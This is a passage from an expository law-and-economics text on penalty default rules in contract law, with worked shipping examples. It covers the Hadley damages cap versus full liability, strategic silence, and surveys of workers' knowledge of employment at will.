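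Under full liability, it is the low-value buyers who must decide whether to speak. Let *p*ₐ be the price that carriers charge when they cannot tell buyers apart, and *w* what the contract is worth to a low-value buyer when the carrier takes an average amount of care. A low-value buyer stays silent if

*w* − *v*ₗ > *p*ₐ − *p*ₗ − *c*

Schwartz and Scott print this condition with *c* added instead of subtracted. That must be a slip, because buyers would then become more willing to opt out as the cost of doing so rose. In the shipping example the left side is zero, since a fully compensated shipper gains nothing from extra care. A low-loss shipper therefore stays silent if *c* is more than it could save on the price.

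With 10 high-loss shippers in 100 and an opt-out cost of 1, the high-loss shippers disclose under the cap, but no one discloses under full liability. If half the shippers are high-loss instead, the price under full liability is 5. A low-loss shipper can then save 3 by spending 1, so all the low-loss shippers disclose. Either rule now separates the two kinds.

For every 100 shippers, the combined cost of care, delays and opting out is as follows:

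| High-loss shippers | Who opts out of the cap | Total cost under the cap | Who opts out of full liability | Total cost under full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The 10 high-loss | 260 | Nobody | 280 |
| 15 | The 15 high-loss | 290 | The 85 low-loss | 360 |
| 50 | The 50 high-loss | 500 | The 50 low-loss | 500 |
| 90 | The 90 high-loss | 740 | The 10 low-loss | 660 |

The cap is better when high-loss shippers are few, and full liability is better when they are many. With 50 of each type, the total is 500 under either rule. It would also be 500 if full liability applied and nobody opted out, because the saving on care from opting out equals the cost of speaking. A drafter should worry most about the market with 15 high-loss shippers. Low-loss shippers start to opt out of full liability once more than one shipper in eight is high-loss, so slightly underestimating the number of high-loss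 shippers could mean 85 opt-outs where the drafter expected none.

The rule that most shippers dislike is not the better one in any of these markets. This follows from Bebchuk and Shavell's assumptions, not from the particular figures. In their model, a buyer who speaks gains at least as much as buyers as a whole gain from its speaking. Under the cap, this is because a silent high-value buyer gets even less care than the average buyer ought to have. Under full liability, a low-value buyer who speaks also stops subsidising the others. So whenever it is worth having the smaller group speak, its members will speak under the rule they dislike, which is the one the larger group likes. An unpopular rule can still do better by keeping everybody quiet when speaking is not worth the expense, but a penalty default is meant to make people speak.

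This result makes the drafter's task easier than Schwartz and Scott suggest, because the drafter only needs to know which group of buyers is larger if the information is worth having. It also weakens the case for penalty defaults in the strict sense. But it assumes competition, two kinds of buyer and an equal cost of opting out for both. As Ayres and Gertner noted, the rule most buyers don't want can be more efficient if the smaller group would find it much harder to opt out.

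Geis gives an example in which the unpopular rule, a cap on liability, appears to produce more welfare than full liability. Of 100 buyers, 35 value performance at $50 and 65 at $500. Sellers can spend $5, $25 or $100 on care, for a 40%, 60% or 80% chance of performing. Opting out costs a low-value buyer $15 and a high-value buyer $10. Under full liability, a low-value buyer would gain only $10 from the cheapest care instead of the middle level, so it does not opt out, and total welfare is $18,050. Under the cap, a high-value buyer gains $25 from the best care, so it opts out, and total welfare rises to $19,375.

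But for simplicity, Geis omits sellers' expected damages from their prices. Under full liability, a seller who could not tell the buyers apart would have to charge $162, with $25 for care and $137 for expected damages. A low-value buyer who accepted a limit of $50 would pay only $35, so it would spend the $15 needed to opt out. Full liability would then separate the buyers too, and total welfare would be $19,500, slightly more than under the cap.

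Even where a headcount is enough, drafters have to know whether carriers could use the information. Schwartz and Scott note that rail, road and air carriers might all need different rules, and that each handles many types of cargo. Opting out takes a lawyer's time and can also make the other party suspicious. For example, a seller may suspect that a buyer who asks for a long warranty will use the goods carelessly. The drafting committees cannot hold hearings, call expert witnesses or pay for studies.

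The facts are hard to recover even for *Hadley*. Bebchuk and Shavell asked Gerard Turnbull, who had written a history of Pickford's, whether the firm sold special contracts for assured delivery in the 1850s. He knew of no surviving records that would settle this. The shaft reached London in good time but stayed there for several days. It then went on by canal, with a load of iron for the same engineers, instead of by rail as it should have. Bebchuk and Shavell think that probably nobody in London knew about the mill. In that case, telling the clerk in Gloucester more would have helped only if he had passed it on.

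Schwartz and Scott limit their argument to commercial contracts and private drafting bodies, and accept that a legislature may be better placed to make rules. They also think lawmakers can predict a rule's effects more easily when it covers a small field. Their example is Delaware's corporate law, which a specialised court applies repeatedly to the same kind of case. A legislature also set Wisconsin's default interest rate, which, as applied to consumer lenders, concerns a single number in one kind of deal.

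Lawmakers' ignorance is equally a problem for majoritarian defaults. In another of Schwartz and Scott's examples, two thirds of the firms in an industry gain 100 each from one termination rule, and the rest gain only from another. Drafters who want to maximize total gains should still choose the minority's rule if its members would gain more than 200 each. Drafters who cannot discover facts like these have little basis for choosing either kind of default, though a mistake probably does more harm with a penalty default, since parties who fail to replace it are worse off.

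### Whether carriers could get the information themselves

Even a lawmaker with perfect data would have to consider whether the parties could manage without a penalty default. Kostritsky (1998), in *"Why Infer"?*, objected that Ayres and Gertner showed that customers who conceal their type cause a loss, but did not ask whether private methods such as screening could prevent it more cheaply. Her test comes from the economist Oliver Williamson, who presumed an arrangement to be efficient unless someone could describe a better one that people could put in place at a net gain. On this view, an advocate of a penalty default must show both that silence causes a loss and that the default would do better than anything the parties could arrange themselves.

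A carrier could screen its customers by posting two prices, say 2 for ordinary carriage with liability limited to 20 and 7 for careful carriage with liability limited to 100. The two kinds of shipper would then choose different services, whatever the default was. If posting a price list costs less than having shippers raise the subject of liability one at a time, the default hardly matters.

Kostritsky's test does not itself show that private methods are better, because the comparison requires much the same figures that drafters lack. But a carrier knows its own costs and can withdraw a price list that doesn't work.

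In a 2006 article for the FSU Law Review symposium, the economist Eric Maskin asked whether there was a theoretical reason to have penalty defaults, leaving aside whether the law contains any. He proposed a private solution that would not require anyone to opt out. As Schwartz and Scott describe the scheme, carriers promise every shipper full compensation. They charge the average price to shippers who say nothing and slightly less to those who state what punctual delivery is worth to them. Since the compensation is the same either way, every shipper takes the discount, and the carriers learn how much each shipper values punctual delivery without anyone having to negotiate a different contract.

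In the market with 10 high-loss shippers, the average price is 2.8. Once all the shippers announce their values, carriers can take extra care with just the 10 valuable parcels. This reduces the average cost of a shipment to 2.5, so carriers can offer a discount of up to 0.3. The scheme works if announcing a value takes a few seconds and costs almost nothing.

Schwartz and Scott ask whether Maskin's scheme would still work if credible announcements were costly. In this market it fails once an announcement costs more than 0.3, because carriers cannot afford a discount large enough to cover it. The cap works as long as opting out costs less than 3. Its limit is ten times higher because only shippers with a lot to gain have to opt out, whereas every shipper has to announce a value under Maskin's scheme. His scheme therefore needs announcing a value to cost much less than opting out. In Bebchuk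 and Shavell's model, opting out is simply stating one's value, so the two cost the same.

It is also doubtful that shippers would announce their true values. In Maskin's scheme they pay the same price whatever value they announce, and if the parcel is late they recover their actual loss, so they gain nothing from either lying or telling the truth. Suppose a low-loss shipper expects to recover only half its loss of 20, perhaps because claims take time and lawyers cost money. It would bear the other 10 itself, so halving the chance of delay is worth 0.5 to it. By announcing a value of 100, it gets the extra care at no extra charge. If every shipper in that position does the same, the carrier learns nothing from the announcements. A shipper that opts out of a cap is more believable because it has to pay 7 instead of 2.

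Competition may also undermine the scheme. With equal numbers of the two kinds, low-loss shippers would pay at least 4.5 even after the largest discount carriers could afford. A rival could offer them a limit of 20 for a price of 2, and they would accept if changing the contract cost them 1. Carriers would still learn which shippers were low-loss, but only because those shippers had opted out after all.

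According to the abstract of Ayres's reply, Maskin "seems to claim" that penalty defaults are not efficient. Schwartz and Scott report that Ayres considers examples of this sort too restrictive, because many existing rules succeed in getting parties to reveal private information. This does not rebut Maskin on shipping, where a carrier that already sets prices could perhaps add a discount. Ayres's answer is stronger for other contracts, because a court cannot offer two coal merchants a discount for writing down a quantity, and a borrower who has never heard of a lender's 24% rate cannot design a scheme to reveal it.

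### Attempts to measure the effects

Before the symposium, Posner had argued that economic models of contract law give lawmakers no usable advice. He thought nobody could measure important quantities such as the value buyers place on performance, and that even someone who measured each of them could not work out their combined effect. Geis tried to answer both objections in his study of *Hadley*.

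He used marketing research for his measurements. In 2002 Klaus Wertenbroch and Bernd Skiera had published experiments on what people would pay for a can of Coca-Cola, a piece of pound cake and an ergonomic pen. Each participant made an offer, and the experimenters then picked a price at random. If the price was no higher than the offer, the participant had to buy at that price. Otherwise there was no sale. Someone who would pay 5 for the pen but offers 3 will miss a bargain if the price turns out to be 4, while someone who offers 7 may have to buy it for 6. Participants therefore do best by offering the most they would actually pay. Maskin's discount gives shippers no comparable reason to be honest, since they lose nothing by making a false announcement.

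Geis combined these values with other variables in a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs. Each run has 100 buyers, whose values come from a distribution fitted to the experimental data. Each buyer's value up to a fixed amount is an ordinary loss that any breach causes. The rest is a consequential loss, like the mill's profits, which the buyer suffers only with some probability. The seller can take low, medium or high care. Buyers decide whether to reveal their kind, and if enough do, the seller also adjusts its care for those who stay silent. Geis then compares total welfare under *Hadley* and under full liability.

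*Hadley* usually performed better in all three markets. Geis warns that the result can reverse if high-value buyers are much more likely than others to suffer consequential losses, if they face much higher costs of opting out, or if low-value buyers get most of the benefit of better-matched care. He assumed perfect competition throughout and says market power might change the findings.

The study shows that Posner was too pessimistic about measuring buyers' values, at least for cheap consumer goods. It answers Posner's second objection less well, because Geis had data only on those values and had to assume the cost and effect of care, the cost of opting out and how often buyers suffer consequential losses. Geis's simulated low-value buyers also decide whether to speak by much the same comparison as in his example with 35 and 65 buyers, so they probably speak too rarely under full liability.

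Data on what people would pay for a can of Coca-Cola are also a poor guide to what they would lose if it were not delivered. Buyers do not negotiate damages clauses for soft drinks, and Geis acknowledges that researchers have not tried the procedure on complicated contracts, such as one to build an oil refinery.

In *An Experiment in the Optimal Precision of Contract Default Rules* (2006), Geis went on to ask whether lawmakers should set one default for everybody or different ones for different markets. Simple rules often did better than complex ones in the markets he tested, although he again had to assume some of the figures. He suggests that the law should usually keep defaults simple and let the parties make finer adjustments. If that holds more widely, Schwartz and Scott's point about rail, road and air carriers is weaker, because drafters would not need to know the details of every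 trade.

Real buyers come in more than two kinds, so a lawmaker also has to decide how high to set a cap. Bebchuk and Shavell observed that if losses vary continuously, buyers with losses above the cap want to speak up to get more protection, and those with losses far below it want to do so to get a lower price. In "Quantifying Foreseeability", also from the 2006 symposium, Oren Bar-Gill calculated the best cap for such a market, assuming perfect competition among sellers. When speaking up is easy, the best cap is well above the average buyer's loss. It is lower if sellers have better technology for performing their contracts, and higher if buyers are more alike. Bar-Gill also identified conditions under which setting the cap correctly raises welfare significantly.

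A cap well above the average is close to what Posner thinks courts already apply when they call a loss unforeseeable. Bar-Gill's results could help a court that has no exact figures. For example, evidence that a carrier's customers all had similar amounts at stake would be a reason to set the cap higher. To decide how much higher, the court would need to know about the losses of customers who never sued.

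## When does a party gain by keeping quiet despite the penalty?

Bebchuk and Shavell's case for a cap on damages assumes that carriers compete, so a shipper who discloses a large potential loss pays only what that loss costs the carrier. But a customer haggling over price tries to seem willing to go without the service, and under a cap it can get full cover only by revealing how much it needs the delivery just before the carrier names a price. In 1990 Johnston argued in *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* that the economic analysis of *Hadley* had overlooked this, and that a customer with a lot at stake may do better to keep quiet and accept the penalty.

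### Charging for the information

In the shipping example, a shipper with 100 at stake has a total cost of 10 if it stays silent under a cap of 20, and 7 if it discloses. Suppose now that the carrier has some market power, and adds a mark-up of *m* to the price for any shipper it knows to have a valuable parcel. If opting out costs *c*, the shipper's total after disclosing is 7 + *m* + *c*, so it gains by speaking only if

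*m* + *c* < 3

If *c* is 1, a mark-up of 2 is enough to make silence the sensible choice for the shipper. Silence is still wasteful, because the mark-up only moves money from the shipper to the carrier, and the two together would be 2 better off if the shipper spoke.

The mark-up could be much larger than 2. In Johnston's simplest model, the carrier makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing what delivery is worth to each customer. Customers who would have paid far more than the price keep the difference, which economists call an informational rent. Suppose low-loss shippers would pay at most 15 for carriage with full cover, and high-loss shippers at most 40. If most customers are low-loss, the carrier does best to charge everyone 15 with a cap of 20. A high-loss shipper expects to bear 8 in uncovered losses, so the capped service is worth 32 to it and it gains 17 by buying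 at 15. If the carrier learns that this shipper is high-loss, it can offer it only full cover at 40. The shipper would then lose its gain of 17 in exchange for extra care that is worth 3 to the two of them together.

This depends on the carrier setting its price after the shipper discloses. A carrier that posts its prices in advance and sticks to them cannot exploit a disclosure in this way. If it sold the capped service at 15 and full cover at just under 22, a high-loss shipper with an opt-out cost of 1 would choose full cover. The carrier would earn almost 15 on that parcel instead of 13, so even a monopolist has a reason to post these prices in advance.

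Johnston accepts that menus can draw out the information but expects them to cause other problems. A carrier that wants high-value customers to buy the expensive contract has a reason to make the cheap one worse than it need be. *The Effect of Bargaining Power on Contract Design* reaches a similar conclusion about contracts in general: a party with overwhelming power may worsen the non-price terms to capture more of the gains. The carrier may also stop serving low-value customers altogether. With equal numbers of the two kinds of shipper, it could earn 32 on each pair by selling only full cover at 39, compared with about 28 from the menu. Johnston thinks both kinds of customer might be better off in that situation with a compulsory limit on liability, which the carrier would never agree to voluntarily.

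### How silence changes the better default

Johnston concluded that parties can usually bargain around a generous default, such as full liability for a carrier, more easily than around a restrictive one, such as a cap on liability. Under full liability, the price is high enough to put off customers with little at stake. If a customer says it will ship only with less cover at a lower price, the carrier often does well to agree because it may win business it would otherwise have lost, even though some customers who say this are bluffing. Under a cap, a customer who asks for full cover would probably have shipped anyway, so the carrier gains no new business by agreeing and can profit only from the higher price.

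Johnston first made this argument for a carrier whose level of care never changes. That assumption removes the main benefit of disclosure, so little about the *Hadley* rule follows from the argument alone. But the point about which customers want to disclose does not depend on the assumption, since customers usually prefer to be seen as unwilling to pay much.

Ayres and Gertner took up the same problem in 1992, in "Strategic Contractual Inefficiency and the Optimal Choice of Legal Rules". They too assumed that the carrier has market power, and found that strategic withholding can change which default is best. In the shipping example, suppose half of 100 shippers are high-loss and opting out costs 1. Carriers charge silent customers the cost of serving them, but add 2.5 for a customer who reveals a valuable parcel and 0.5 for one who asks for less cover.

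Under the cap, a high-loss shipper would spend 3.5 to gain 3, so no shipper discloses, and the combined cost of care and delays for the 100 shippers is 600. Under full liability, a low-loss shipper spends 1.5 to save at least 3, so they all opt out, and the combined cost is 500, including the cost of opting out. Without the mark-ups, the combined cost would be 500 under either rule. If only 10 of the 100 shippers are high-loss, the mark-up raises the cost under the cap from 260 to 280, the same as under full liability, so withholding eliminates the cap's advantage in that market.

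Small differences in the cost of opting out can also determine whether shippers speak. With a mark-up of 2.5, every high-loss shipper speaks if opting out costs 0.4, and none does if it costs 0.6. Ayres later cited his work with Gertner as showing that the best rule can depend on subtle differences in the parties' costs of contracting. Adler quotes the two as concluding in their 1992 article that there was "small hope that lawmakers will be able to divine the efficient rule in practice".

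### What the carrier would have to admit

The carrier may also be keeping secret how often it delivers late. A shipper who thinks delays are rare has little reason to pay for more cover. Suppose the true chance of delay is 10%, but a shipper with 100 at stake believes it is 4%. It expects staying silent to cost 5.2, made up of 2 for carriage and 3.2 in uncovered losses. Full cover at 7 therefore seems too expensive, although it would actually save the shipper 3 on average. Even if opting out were free, the shipper would refuse full cover unless it believed that more than one parcel in 16 arrived late.

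To correct the mistake, the carrier would have to admit that it delivers one parcel in ten late, and a customer who hears that may choose another carrier. So Johnston thinks the carrier has little interest in raising the subject either. Under full liability, a carrier that wants to sell a cheaper contract with limited liability doesn't have this problem, because it can boast about its punctuality.

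A reliable carrier could, however, promise to pay 100 for a late parcel as proof of its quality, because the promise would cost an unreliable carrier more. Johnston agrees that reliable carriers have an advantage in selling full cover, but he argues that under a cap their higher prices already identify them. He seems optimistic about how much customers can learn from a price.

A shipper who wants compensation without negotiating with the carrier can buy insurance from a third party, such as the underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Cover for the remaining 80 would cost about 8, which brings the shipper's total cost to 10, the same as if it had stayed silent and uninsured. The shipper now has certainty, but it has told the insurer, not the carrier, that the parcel is valuable. Insurers could charge more to customers of unreliable carriers, which would give carriers a reason to improve their service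 in general, but carriers still would not know which parcel needs extra care.

Johnston also looked for signs that shippers behave as the theory predicts. He surveyed hundreds of cases reported over the previous 120 years on consequential losses and found hardly any in which the injured party claimed to have warned the other side of an unusually large loss. One exception was *Affiliated Foods v. Puerto Rico Marine Management* (1986). The plaintiff said it had told the carrier exactly how a failed delivery would harm it, and the carrier had allegedly answered that it could not promise delivery at a particular time or place. The court treated this answer as a refusal to accept the risk.

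Johnston calls the survey informal and concedes that it doesn't test the theory directly. American courts now allow recovery of most losses that the other side had reason to foresee, so many customers have no need to give a special warning. A shipper who obtained full cover and was paid would not appear in the reported cases. Still, the silence about warnings is a little surprising, because anyone suing over a large loss has good reason to claim that it gave one, whether or not it did.

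Some customers have a more respectable reason for silence than wanting a low price: they want to keep their business plans private. In *British Columbia Saw-Mills v. Nettleship* (1868), the missing cargo was meant for a new sawmill that might have been very profitable as the first in its area. Johnston compares its owner with the tobacco buyer in *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), who knew before the seller did that a peace treaty had ended the War of 1812. Chief Justice Marshall wrote that the buyer had no duty to share the news. Johnston asks why the law should let a speculator profit from a few hours' head start, yet penalise the builder of a sawmill for keeping its plans to itself. The cases differ somewhat, since the sawmill owner wants the carrier to insure its profits and the tobacco buyer asked the seller for no insurance. A shipper can also state the size of its loss without explaining its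 source, though a large enough figure may be all the information a carrier with market power needs to charge more.

### Hiding among other customers

Competition would remove the mark-up, since a carrier that overcharged for valuable parcels would lose that business to a rival. Even so, the problem Adler identified in 1999 would remain.

In the shipping example, a late parcel always causes its owner a known loss. Under a cap of 20, the carrier therefore pays 20 for any late parcel from a silent customer, whoever sent it. A high-loss shipper costs the carrier no more than its neighbours and gains nothing from being taken for one of them. Adler objected that real losses are uncertain. A miller whose shaft is late may lose a fortune, or may have a mechanic who gets the mill running without it. Customers then differ in how likely they are to lose anything, as well as in how much they might lose.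 Adler gives these figures for losses beyond the direct cost of a failed delivery:

| | Low-risk shipper | High-risk shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if delivery fails | 60% chance of 100 | 90% chance of 200 |
| Average loss per failure | 60 | 180 |
| Average claim under a cap of 100 | 60 | 90 |

The result depends on the last row, where a high-risk shipper costs the carrier 50% more than a low-risk one even with the cap, because it claims more often. The carrier can't identify a high-risk shipper afterwards, since one that loses 200 can claim 100 and not mention the rest.

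To see whether such a shipper would speak, suppose one delivery in ten fails, extra care costs 7 and halves the failures, and 10 shippers in 100 are high-risk. Carriers compete, so prices equal expected costs.

If all shippers stay silent, the average claim is 63 and the price is 6.3. Carriers take no extra care, because it would save them only about 3 in claims. A high-risk shipper pays the 6.3 and bears an expected uncovered loss of 9, for a total of 15.3. If it discloses its risk and asks for full cover, the carrier takes extra care, because that now saves 9 in claims, and charges 16. Silence therefore saves the shipper 0.7, even if opting out costs nothing.

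A high-risk shipper that stays silent costs the carrier 9 in claims but pays only 6.3, and the other customers cover the remaining 2.7. If the shipper discloses its risk, it gains 2 from better care but loses the 2.7 subsidy, leaving it 0.7 worse off than if it had kept quiet.

This can be combined with the mark-up. Let *G* be what better care saves after paying for itself, and *s* the subsidy that a silent party receives from other customers. The party speaks only if

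*G* > *s* + *m* + *c*

Disclosure benefits the parties as a whole whenever *G* is greater than *c*, because *s* and *m* only move money between them. Lawmakers can lower *c*, but if *s* and *m* add up to more than *G*, disclosure won't happen even when opting out is free.

### When only some of them speak

The subsidy also depends on what other high-risk shippers do. Suppose that half of the 100 shippers are high-risk. If all of them stay silent, the average claim is 75 and the price is 7.5, so a silent high-risk shipper's total is 16.5. It could get full cover for 16 by disclosing, so some will disclose if opting out is free. Each disclosure lowers the average claim among the shippers who stay silent, and the price falls with it. Once 25 have disclosed, the price is 7 and a silent high-risk shipper's total is 16, the same as if it disclosed, so the other 25 have no reason to do so.

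The model does not determine which 25 leave, because the high-risk shippers are identical and, at these prices, each is indifferent between leaving and staying. Adler doubted that a real market would settle at such a point, because shippers decide separately and carriers cannot tell who is left among the silent. Carriers might set their prices too high or too low, and so take the wrong amount of care.

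To predict the outcome, a lawmaker would have to know how likely each kind of shipper is to suffer every possible level of loss, not just the average loss. As an analogy, Adler says that many Americans could guess men's average height quite well, but few would have any idea what share of men are taller than six foot five.

If shippers will stay silent under either rule, Adler prefers full liability, because carriers then take losses above the cap into account. The choice of rule makes no difference in the example with 10 high-risk shippers, because carriers would take no extra care either way, but it matters when carriers can increase their care in small steps.

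### Harsher caps and fixed sums

One response is to make the penalty harsher by lowering the cap. If the cap falls from 100 to 60 in the market with 10 high-risk shippers, silent customers pay 3.78, but a high-risk shipper that stays silent also faces an expected uncovered loss of 12.6. Its total is then 16.38, so it does better to pay 16 for full cover. A lower cap works because it shrinks the claims that other customers subsidise. Adler warns that it also leaves low-risk shippers without cover for part of an ordinary loss and gives carriers less reason to look after those shippers' parcels.

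A fixed payment could also replace the cap. The carrier would owe it whenever delivery failed, whatever the loss. If the payment is 60, every silent customer costs the carrier the same amount, so nobody receives a subsidy. A silent high-risk shipper pays 6 and bears an expected shortfall of 12, for a total of 18. Full cover would cost it only 16, so it speaks up.

But low-risk shippers would collect 60 even in the 40% of failures where they lose nothing. Adler expects some of them to claim that a trivial slip is a breach. If a contract is no longer worth performing, a shipper might also hold out for a large payment before releasing the carrier. Shippers with large losses would bear part of them, which matters to anyone who dislikes risk. A court would also have to calculate the average loss for each trade, so the rule would be less simple than it looks.

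### The exchange of 1999

Ayres and Gertner replied to Adler in the same issue of the Stanford Law Review, and so did Bebchuk and Shavell (1999), in *Reconsidering Contractual Liability and the Incentive to Reveal Information*. Bebchuk and Shavell regarded Adler's model as a natural extension of their own, but still thought that lawmakers should consider how liability rules affect disclosure. According to Adler, in *Hadley reprise*, both pairs accepted his central point that parties may pool on a penalty default even when the carrier has no market power, but stressed that such pooling is neither inevitable nor necessarily common.

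Adler agreed with them "emphatically". He had claimed that the set of circumstances in which penalty defaults are efficient is narrower than scholars had previously understood, and he denied saying that the set is narrow. In an earlier draft he had suggested that doubts about separation favoured the traditional majoritarian approach, but he removed that suggestion, calling it glib.

So little was left to argue about in theory, but neither side measured how large the subsidy usually is. There are some reasons to think it will often be small. The subsidy exists only if customers with large losses also make more claims below the cap. A business that would lose 200 but is no more likely than its neighbours to lose the first 100 has no subsidy to protect by keeping quiet. Adler also assumes that the carrier cannot tell what kind of shipper it has from the damages the shipper has suffered. That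 is reasonable for someone who sends one parcel, but a carrier with ten years of claims from the same factory probably knows roughly what the factory costs it, whether or not the factory has opted out.

### Requests that give something away

Some facts make a party a worse customer in every respect. Adler illustrates this with *Empire Volkswagen v. World Wide Volkswagen Corp.*, a 1987 case about a franchise agreement. Empire sold Fords as well as Volkswagens. The agreement didn't say whether Empire could do this, but it let Volkswagen set showroom standards, and the court held that this included a right to insist on an exclusive dealership.

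Adler imagines exclusive dealing as a penalty default. Strong dealers expect to sell enough cars of one make in any economy, so they don't mind it. Weak dealers would like to be free to sell other makes in a recession. But if they ask for that freedom, the manufacturer learns that they are weak and charges them more for finance, because they are more likely to go bankrupt and leave their loans unpaid. Many will accept exclusivity to keep the cheaper finance. Adler admits that the example is speculative, and nothing in the court's opinion suggests that it was thinking about disclosure. He also finds it hard to think of any term, other than one about damages, that would reliably penalise only one kind of party.

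Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, gives simpler examples. An athlete who asks an employer for extra health insurance may seem to be hiding an injury and receive a lower salary offer. A factory that asks its supplier to guarantee a minimum quantity each month may seem to have nowhere else to buy, and the supplier may raise its price. Either request can have these effects even if the inference is wrong. Rasmusen traces the idea to several works of the early 1990s, including the 1992 article by Ayres and Gertner.

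He adds another reason for suspicion, unrelated to the proposer's secrets, which is that a clause can be easy to write but hard to understand. Suppose a timber merchant offers to deliver a load for an extra $50. The offer is worth taking if a driver would charge the buyer $80, but not if a driver would charge $30. A buyer who doesn't know what a driver would charge may refuse. A party who can't tell whether a complicated clause is worth accepting may also refuse it, even if it would have helped both sides. If people expect such refusals, they won't bother to draft the clause. But a proposer whose clause is refused loses only the effort of writing it, whereas the athlete gets a worse salary offer than if he had kept quiet.

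A posted price list reduces both problems. The carrier has already set its prices and has nothing new to read, and the customer, as Adler notes, only has to tick a box. A tick box would hardly work for a dealer who wants to sell two makes of car in a recession, because the parties would have to agree on what counts as a recession.

### Warnings that cost nothing

A penalty default may fail if opting out costs so little that everyone does it. Consider a shipper that usually loses 20 when a parcel is late but has a one in twenty chance of losing 100. Warning the carrier would lift the cap of 20 on damages, which is worth 0.4 per parcel on average (a 10% chance of delay, times a 5% chance of the larger loss, times the extra 80). If the carrier's price stays the same and a warning costs less than 0.4, the shipper will send one with every parcel. If all ordinary shippers do this, the warnings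 amount to a blanket opt-out.

Charging for full cover solves the problem fairly well, since a shipper like this one would not pay 7 for it. The legal test therefore matters, because it affects whether the carrier gets a chance to charge. Under the older test of tacit agreement, which Justice Holmes favoured, the carrier had that chance. Under the modern reason-to-know test, a line on a consignment note might be enough to make the carrier liable. The carrier can still refuse the risk, as the one in *Affiliated Foods* allegedly did, but only if someone reads the note.

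Johnston sees a similar temptation under full liability. A carrier that learns which parcels are valuable gains 3 on each by taking extra care, so it could afford to pay shippers for that information. Ordinary shippers would then pose as high-loss ones to collect the payment, or to get a contract that fixed damages at 100. Johnston suggests that courts help prevent this when they refuse to enforce a damages clause far above the real loss. That refusal also makes it harder for an honest shipper to avoid a cap on damages, since the obvious way to do so is to write a large sum into the contract.

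When losses are uncertain, the actual loss is also a poor test of whether a party was honest. Adler's high-risk shipper loses nothing in one failure out of ten, and would appear to have lied each time that happened. Courts partly allow for this by asking whether the agreed sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss when the parties made the contract.

### Which rules the objection reaches

The *Hadley* limit is the most vulnerable of the well-known candidates to the objection that silence can pay. A shipper is likely to gain by keeping quiet if it deals once with a powerful carrier that prices each job individually, or if its kind of business has frequent as well as heavily damaging losses. The objection is much weaker where rival carriers post prices for different levels of cover and the extra care makes a big difference. If *G* is high enough, even a heavily subsidised shipper will disclose.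 For example, if care costs 4 instead of 7 in the market with 10 high-risk shippers, *G* is 5, and a high-risk shipper gains 2.3 by disclosing, less the cost of opting out.

Parties usually have no reason to keep quiet under the Uniform Commercial Code's quantity rule. Two firms that agree on 100 tonnes of coal both already know the figure, so neither reveals anything by writing it down. Rasmusen's factory is a partial exception, because asking for a guaranteed quantity reveals that it may have no other supplier. But the Code allows it to avoid this problem by contracting for whatever it turns out to need.

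Wisconsin's 5% interest rate leaves a lender even less to gain from silence. A borrower who hears that the rate is 24% may walk away, but a lender who needs a rate near 24% to make a profit would rather lose the customer than lend at 5%.

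## Do people know the legal rules that would penalise them?

Many people probably don't know that the law gives them a reason to speak, unlike a shipper who keeps quiet to avoid a mark-up. The customers in Johnston's cases may have given few warnings simply because they had never heard of the *Hadley* rule.

Ignorance can defeat a penalty default in two ways. A party that doesn't know the rule penalises it has no reason to disclose information. Even if it knows the rule and does disclose, the other side may not understand the disclosure, which makes it useless. Lawmakers can partly choose which risk to run, because they can penalise either a one-time customer, such as a miller shipping a mill shaft, or a firm that makes the same contract every day.

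### A cap that shippers have never heard of

The table uses the shipping example again, with competing carriers and an opt-out cost of 1. It shows the combined cost of care, delays and opting out for 100 shippers if the carriers always know the law.

| High-loss shippers | Cap, all shippers know the rule | Cap, no shipper knows the rule | Full liability, no shipper knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
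| 10 | 260 | 280 | 280 |
| 15 | 290 | 320 | 320 |
| 50 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| 90 | 740 | 920 | 660 |

If no shipper knows about the cap, no shipper discloses anything, and the carrier takes no extra care with any parcel. Under full liability, the carrier pays for every loss, so it takes extra care whenever the average parcel justifies it. In this model, a cap that shippers don't know about is therefore never better than full liability, and is much worse when valuable parcels are common. This is the reverse of Bebchuk and Shavell's result for sellers who don't realise that high-value buyers exist.

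Learning the rule may not be worth the cost. A high-loss shipper gains 2 per parcel by disclosing, after the cost of opting out. If finding this out takes an hour of legal advice costing 100, it is worthwhile only for a shipper that expects to send more than 50 valuable parcels. According to *Accommodating Legal Ignorance*, ignorance of the law is to some extent sensible, but people often need some legal knowledge to realise that more would be useful. Someone named Eddie who opens "Eddie's Shoe Repair" may not know that the name could infringe a trademark, so he won't consider whether to consult a lawyer.

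### Employment at will

The best evidence on whether people know about an unfavourable default comes from employment. In nearly every American state, an employer may dismiss a worker hired for an indefinite period for any reason or none, unless a statute or a narrow exception forbids it. This rule, employment at will, is a default because the parties can agree that the employer will dismiss only for just cause. They rarely do so outside unionised firms.

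Although nobody designed the at-will employment rule to make workers speak up, it is harsh on them and applies to most private sector jobs, so people should be more likely to know it than other unfavourable defaults. The law professor Richard Epstein defended the rule in 1984 partly because he thought both sides understood it.

In *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, Kim (1997) tested that assumption in St. Louis, Missouri. In 1996 she approached 398 people who were waiting to file unemployment claims, and 337 filled in her questionnaire. She chose job seekers because employers compete on terms mainly for people who are looking for work. She described eight dismissals, specified that none involved a contract or unlawful discrimination, and asked whether each was lawful.

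| Reason for dismissal | Law in Missouri | Respondents who thought it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory performance | Lawful | 8% |
| Lack of work | Lawful | 19% |
| Employer plans to hire somebody cheaper | Lawful | 82% |
| Worker told a supervisor about a colleague's theft | Lawful | 79% |
| Employer wrongly believes the worker stole, and the worker can prove the mistake | Lawful | 87% |
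| Employer dislikes the worker | Lawful | 89% |
| Worker reported fire safety violations to the government | Unlawful | 89% |
| Worker refused to take part in illegal billing | Unlawful | 87% |

Most respondents seem to have assumed that an employer needs a good reason to dismiss someone. That assumption gives the right answer in the first two rows and the last two, and the wrong answer in the other four. On the six dismissals without a good reason, 63% of respondents got exactly two right, and fewer than 10% got more than half right.

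People who have just lost a job may give the answer they hope is true, so Kim told them to say what a court would decide, not what they would like, and promised that nobody at the unemployment agency would see their answers. Workers who know the law may also be better at avoiding dismissal, which would make this group worse informed than most. Better educated and better paid respondents did only slightly better. The 18 people with some graduate education got half of the six questions right on average, and the 14 who had earned at least $50,000 a year got 44% right.

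A market can work well even if some customers are ignorant, because sellers may compete for the informed ones. But St. Louis had no large group of well-informed workers for employers to compete for.

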